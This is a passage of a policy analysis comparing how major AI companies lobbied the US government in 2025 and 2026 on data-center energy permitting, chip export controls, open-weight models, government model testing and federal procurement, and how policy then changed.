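| Smith for Microsoft, May | Standard federal permits, set timelines and one lead agency | Training funds and tax incentives |
| Lehane for OpenAI, October | Faster air and water permits; quicker grid connections | A chip-factory tax credit extended to data centers; grants and loan guarantees |

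PYMNTS listed no energy request among Meta's main points.

OpenAI went furthest in requesting both deregulation and subsidies. It asked for categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects before they approve or fund them. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the detailed study for a whole class of projects. NEPA generally doesn't apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal permit or money, so the exclusions would matter most for power lines and for sites on federal land. Federal loans and grants can trigger a review, so granting OpenAI the subsidies it requested could create some of the delay it wanted removed.

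The case for faster permits is fairly strong. Lehane cited a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete. But the companies also described causes of delay that a waiver from environmental review would not address. Lehane wrote that critical equipment now often takes more than two years to arrive, and Smith thought that a shortage of workers such as electricians and pipefitters was perhaps the single biggest obstacle to building data centers.

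Households could end up paying for the new lines and power plants through their electricity bills. Lehane acknowledged in March that the parties to a new line have to agree on which customers will pay more. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also wanted faster permitting, told OSTP that grid costs should generally fall on whoever causes them. In January 2026 Trump urged technology companies to "pay their own way," and within hours Microsoft promised to pay more for its data centers' electricity (Plautz 2026, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*). This voluntary promise answers part of the objection, but it doesn't bind Microsoft's competitors.

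The environmental objection is harder to resolve with money. A NEPA review is often a community's best chance to learn about a federally backed project and contest it. In October, OpenAI also asked for a fast track through air-pollution review and uniform rules for backup generators, many of which burn diesel. Lehane didn't say how strict those rules should be, so it's unclear whether they would lead to dirtier air.

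The administration moved faster on energy than on copyright. On the day it released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers. He told agencies to look for NEPA exclusions and told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan* noted that the order would require further rulemaking by agencies.

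Some changes followed within three months. According to Lehane, the Energy Department had added a NEPA exclusion for very small reactors on federal sites by late October. The Environmental Protection Agency had announced plans to revise a rule on when builders may start construction before getting an air permit. The Energy Department had also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to take jurisdiction over connecting very large power users to the grid and write standard rules for it. Like preemption, that would shift some authority from the states to the federal government, but here the companies would get a federal rule in exchange.

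## Requests on federal security rules, and where Anthropic wanted more

In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted the AI diffusion rule loosened so they could sell or build more abroad. Anthropic wanted parts of it tightened and was also the most willing to accept mandatory testing of its own models.

### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the rule a week before Trump took office. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. According to Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025), fewer than 20 countries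 were in the top tier and could import chips without a cap. Most countries were in the second tier, where imports were capped. Rivals such as China and Russia were in the third and, as GZERO Media put it, "completely cut off." BIS also put new controls on exporting closed models' weights, the trained parameters that their developers keep private.

The most detailed case against the caps is Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a February 2025 post by its president, Brad Smith. He complained that the second tier included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. Customers there worried they wouldn't be able to buy enough computing power later, and he predicted they would turn to China. Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centers. Microsoft also asked for more money to enforce those standards, Meyer reported,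 because Chinese companies were renting advanced chips from small data centers in Asia and the Middle East that did little to vet their customers.

Smith's prediction depends on China having enough chips to export. Anthropic wrote in July 2025, citing testimony by Commerce officials, that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips. A data center in Warsaw could hardly have bought chips that Huawei couldn't supply in China. Smith's worry makes more sense over a longer period, since a country that builds on one supplier's hardware may be slow to switch.

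Google supported the rule's security goals but feared its effects would be "counterproductive." It promised BIS a fuller analysis by May and also wanted faster licensing.

Lehane proposed giving nearly every country access to chips while still denying them to OpenAI's rivals in China. The three tiers would remain, but a country could join the top one by committing to "democratic AI principles" and posing a fairly low risk of passing chips on. The second tier would shrink to countries with a history of letting chips leak, and the caps on each country's computing power would be removed. Washington would define the democratic principles, so an administration eager for sales could admit almost any country. Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls on China and suggested extending them to chips needed for running models at large scale.

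Anthropic was more worried about chips leaking through second-tier countries. Under the rule, a buyer there could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and the order didn't count against the country's cap. Ten buyers could import nearly 17,000 chips this way. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold but left the number to officials. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for enforcement at BIS, and Google and Microsoft wanted the office to have more resources too.

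Tighter rules would have cost Anthropic less than Microsoft or Google, which sell cloud computing around the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the diffusion rule a "less immediate concern" because it applied further up the supply chain, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs, so it stands to gain commercially if they are short of chips, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

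### Why Anthropic singled out the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It was weak enough at raw calculation to fall outside the existing controls, but it had a lot of fast memory.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The speed of this reading, called memory bandwidth, often limits how fast the model can write. Bandwidth matters even more for reasoning models like R1, which write much more text per answer. It also matters in training, because developers now improve such models through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for a model's initial training, but said that it excelled at generating text.

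Opponents of tight controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a captive market and push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Anthropic replied that China would pursue self-sufficiency whether or not America sold it chips. DeepSeek's release of R1, more than two years after Biden's chip controls began, is harder for Anthropic to explain. Anthropic wrote that controls had "effectively constrained" China's progress, yet it also cited R1 as a warning about Chinese AI. The two claims can be reconciled, because a chip shortage may limit how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits the lab's ability to train one good model. But Anthropic offered no measure of how much the controls had slowed China.

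OpenAI's position here was closer to Anthropic's than it might seem. Lehane never named the H20, but his proposed extension would have covered chips like it, which are good at running models.

### What became of the chip rules

The government halted H20 exports in April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked for controls, and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements. That gave Google and Microsoft most of what they wanted, but it also meant BIS would not enforce the threshold Anthropic wanted lowered. Greenberg Traurig (2026) still described this as a decision not to enforce the requirements, which is less final than a repeal because BIS could start enforcing them. Under an older requirement that remained in force, exporters need a license to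 supply Chinese-owned companies even when those companies are outside China.

Anthropic objected to the H20 reversal on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It praised much of the plan and noted that the plan itself called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. Anthropic argued that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, so selling the H20 to China would relieve a shortage that China couldn't relieve on its own.

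Trump went further in the other direction on 8 December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell the H200 and less advanced chips to China.

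In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also rationing imports through its own licenses, and it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. By then, Chinese-made chips dominated the market, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

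China kept limiting imports after Washington relented, and both sides can cite this as support. It fits Anthropic's view that sales would not make China dependent, but it also fits the warning that controls would permanently drive Chinese customers to domestic suppliers. Nobody can tell which is right without knowing what would have happened if there had been no controls in 2022.

BIS tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Its 132-page rule is meant to stop companies from evading the controls by renting chips in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, noted that some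 of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

The BIS rule is fairly close to what Anthropic had wanted for high-risk countries, though it relies on licenses where Anthropic proposed agreements between governments. It is awkward for Microsoft, which had named Singapore and Indonesia among the friendly countries that deserved better than the second tier. BIS used a 2018 export law to impose the rule without asking for comments first. Export controls are therefore among the easiest federal rules for a company to get loosened, but the government can tighten them just as fast.

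### Open-weight models

Meta spent most of its March filing opposing export controls on open-weight models such as Llama. The diffusion rule covered only closed weights, but Meta feared that the administration might extend the controls to open ones. It argued that this would take the United States "out of that race" and let DeepSeek set the standard for everyone else. Axios reported that Mozilla called such controls heavy-handed and that IBM wanted export policy to focus on hardware.

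A license requirement works poorly for open-weight models. Once a developer posts a model for anyone to download, it can't check who takes a copy, so a control strict enough to work would amount to a ban on publishing. That is a good reason to be wary of such a control, but the inability to check who downloads a model also makes the risk hard to manage after release. Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

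Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" without saying whether these included open ones. Lehane was noncommittal, saying that any controls on weights should balance protecting American technology against spreading it, and that the country needed both open and closed models.

### Who should test models, and who should decide

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national-security risks. It asked the administration to:

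- keep the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with companies;
- have NIST develop evaluations with the intelligence agencies and AI developers;
- give the testers classified computing facilities and hire people who understand both AI and security.

If evidence then showed that AI systems posed critical national-security risks, Anthropic said, developers "like Anthropic" should be required to test for them. This request put off the decision on compulsory testing until the government could judge the evidence.

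Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at some tasks involved in developing biological weapons, and that R1 had answered most of the questions about such weapons that Anthropic's testers asked it, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. The R1 result is a better argument for government testers than for a legal duty to submit models before release. The government can't easily impose that duty on DeepSeek, but government staff can download the model and test it.

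As Jones observed, a testing requirement would also have changed little for Anthropic, which had already let the American and British governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The burden would fall mostly on companies that don't volunteer for testing. This would give Anthropic an advantage over them, but getting those companies' models tested is also the main reason to have a requirement.

Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major risks. It also proposed that each developer work with its home government on testing, and that other countries accept the results. This would spare companies from repeating similar tests in each country. But foreign governments might reasonably hesitate to rely on American tests that are voluntary.

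OpenAI's testing would also be voluntary, and companies that took part would get preemption in return. In October Lehane argued that federal regulation "should not outpace consensus-based standards." This is the best argument against a mandate, because experts don't agree on which tests reliably detect a dangerous ability, and a law written too early could make companies keep running poor ones. Anthropic's condition partly answers this objection, since the government would spend some time building tests before requiring any.

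The companies disagreed much less about the testing institute. Lehane asked that the institute, by then called CAISI, get enough staff and technical resources, and that the information companies shared with it be exempt from public-records requests. Microsoft supported NIST, which includes CAISI. Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan's endorsement of CAISI's evaluations of frontier models, but had hoped the plan would do more to make developers publish how they test for catastrophic risks.

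### Counting the word "safety"

Platformer took the March filings as a sign that the companies had heeded Vice President JD Vance's warning against "hand-wringing about safety." It counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's filing actually contains the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a passage on international standards.

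Counting uses of the word "safety" is a poor way to measure concern about risk, because much of what a safety researcher would have called "safety" in 2023 appears in these filings under "national security," a phrase the new administration preferred. Google discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and wanted research into making models tamper-proof. Lehane mentioned the same threats, along with cyberattacks.

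The change of vocabulary still left out some harms. Biological weapons fit easily under national security, but biased hiring tools and chatbots that harm lonely teenagers don't. Anthropic did include one less familiar concern, asking for a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models," which can act on their own for long periods. By October OpenAI was using the word "safety" freely again, partly because it had become useful for requesting deregulation.

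### Security approvals and rules that slow testing

Lehane wrote in March that FedRAMP approval took 12 to 18 months, while commercial security reviews took one to three, and that there was "no clear evidence" that the longer process made government data safer. He gave no source for the figures, and a commercial review doesn't have to satisfy the same requirements. Still, an agency that waits a year may approve a model that its maker has already replaced.

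Some of the criteria Lehane suggested for his fast track concerned security, such as a recent test by outside hackers. Another was that the company's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That criterion would help OpenAI qualify, but a good exam score has no bearing on whether an attacker can get at tax records. Lehane also suggested temporary waivers so that agencies could try tools on real data about a year earlier.

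Google wanted agencies to reuse one another's approvals and to stop adding requirements to products just because they contain AI. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, but it too wanted deregulation in how the government buys and uses AI. It proposed that officials find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. It also wanted a working group of defense and intelligence officials to recommend faster purchasing rules that kept "rigorous security and reliability standards," and asked the White House to remove procedural barriers to using AI.

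OpenAI got much of this quickly. By October, Lehane was praising FedRAMP 20x, a new process that replaced paperwork-heavy reviews with automated checks, and a separate track that gave AI products priority. He asked the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, to adopt something similar. He also wanted agencies to be able to run quick, low-risk pilots before a tool met the full federal accessibility standards, and to sometimes relax the expectation that government data stay in the United States. Under the accessibility request, disabled employees might have to wait for a version they can use.

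Lehane's most persuasive request was about safety testing. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export," even inside the United States. A company may therefore need a license before some of its own researchers can test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. OpenAI asked for a general authorization covering vetted staff, or confirmation that they didn't need one. It also asked for immunity when testing for child-safety failures. In both cases, existing law may make models less safe, though a loose export authorization could spread the knowledge that the controls protect.

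### How positions moved in 2026

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government review of models before their release. This was close to what OpenAI and Google had asked for, but an executive order could not give OpenAI the preemption it wanted in exchange. The government's involvement didn't always stay voluntary. By early July the administration had restricted access to two of the industry's most advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). Smith complained that the country now had "regulation without transparent or complete rules," and said businesses couldn't plan.

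His complaint weakens the case the companies made in 2025 for voluntary testing, when they were comparing a legal requirement with being mostly left alone. If officials are going to restrict models anyway, a statute that defines what a company must do, and when it has done enough, may be less of a burden.

In November 2026, Amodei went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. In March 2025, Anthropic had wanted compulsory testing only if the evidence justified it, and had not asked for the government to have any power to stop a company from training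 a model.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. The charge has some merit, because a rich lab that already runs such tests can absorb the cost more easily than one trying to catch up. The charge would be more convincing if the plan covered start-ups, but Amodei aimed it at frontier labs. The waiting period would also be hardest on companies whose new models are strong enough to speed up their own research, including Anthropic.
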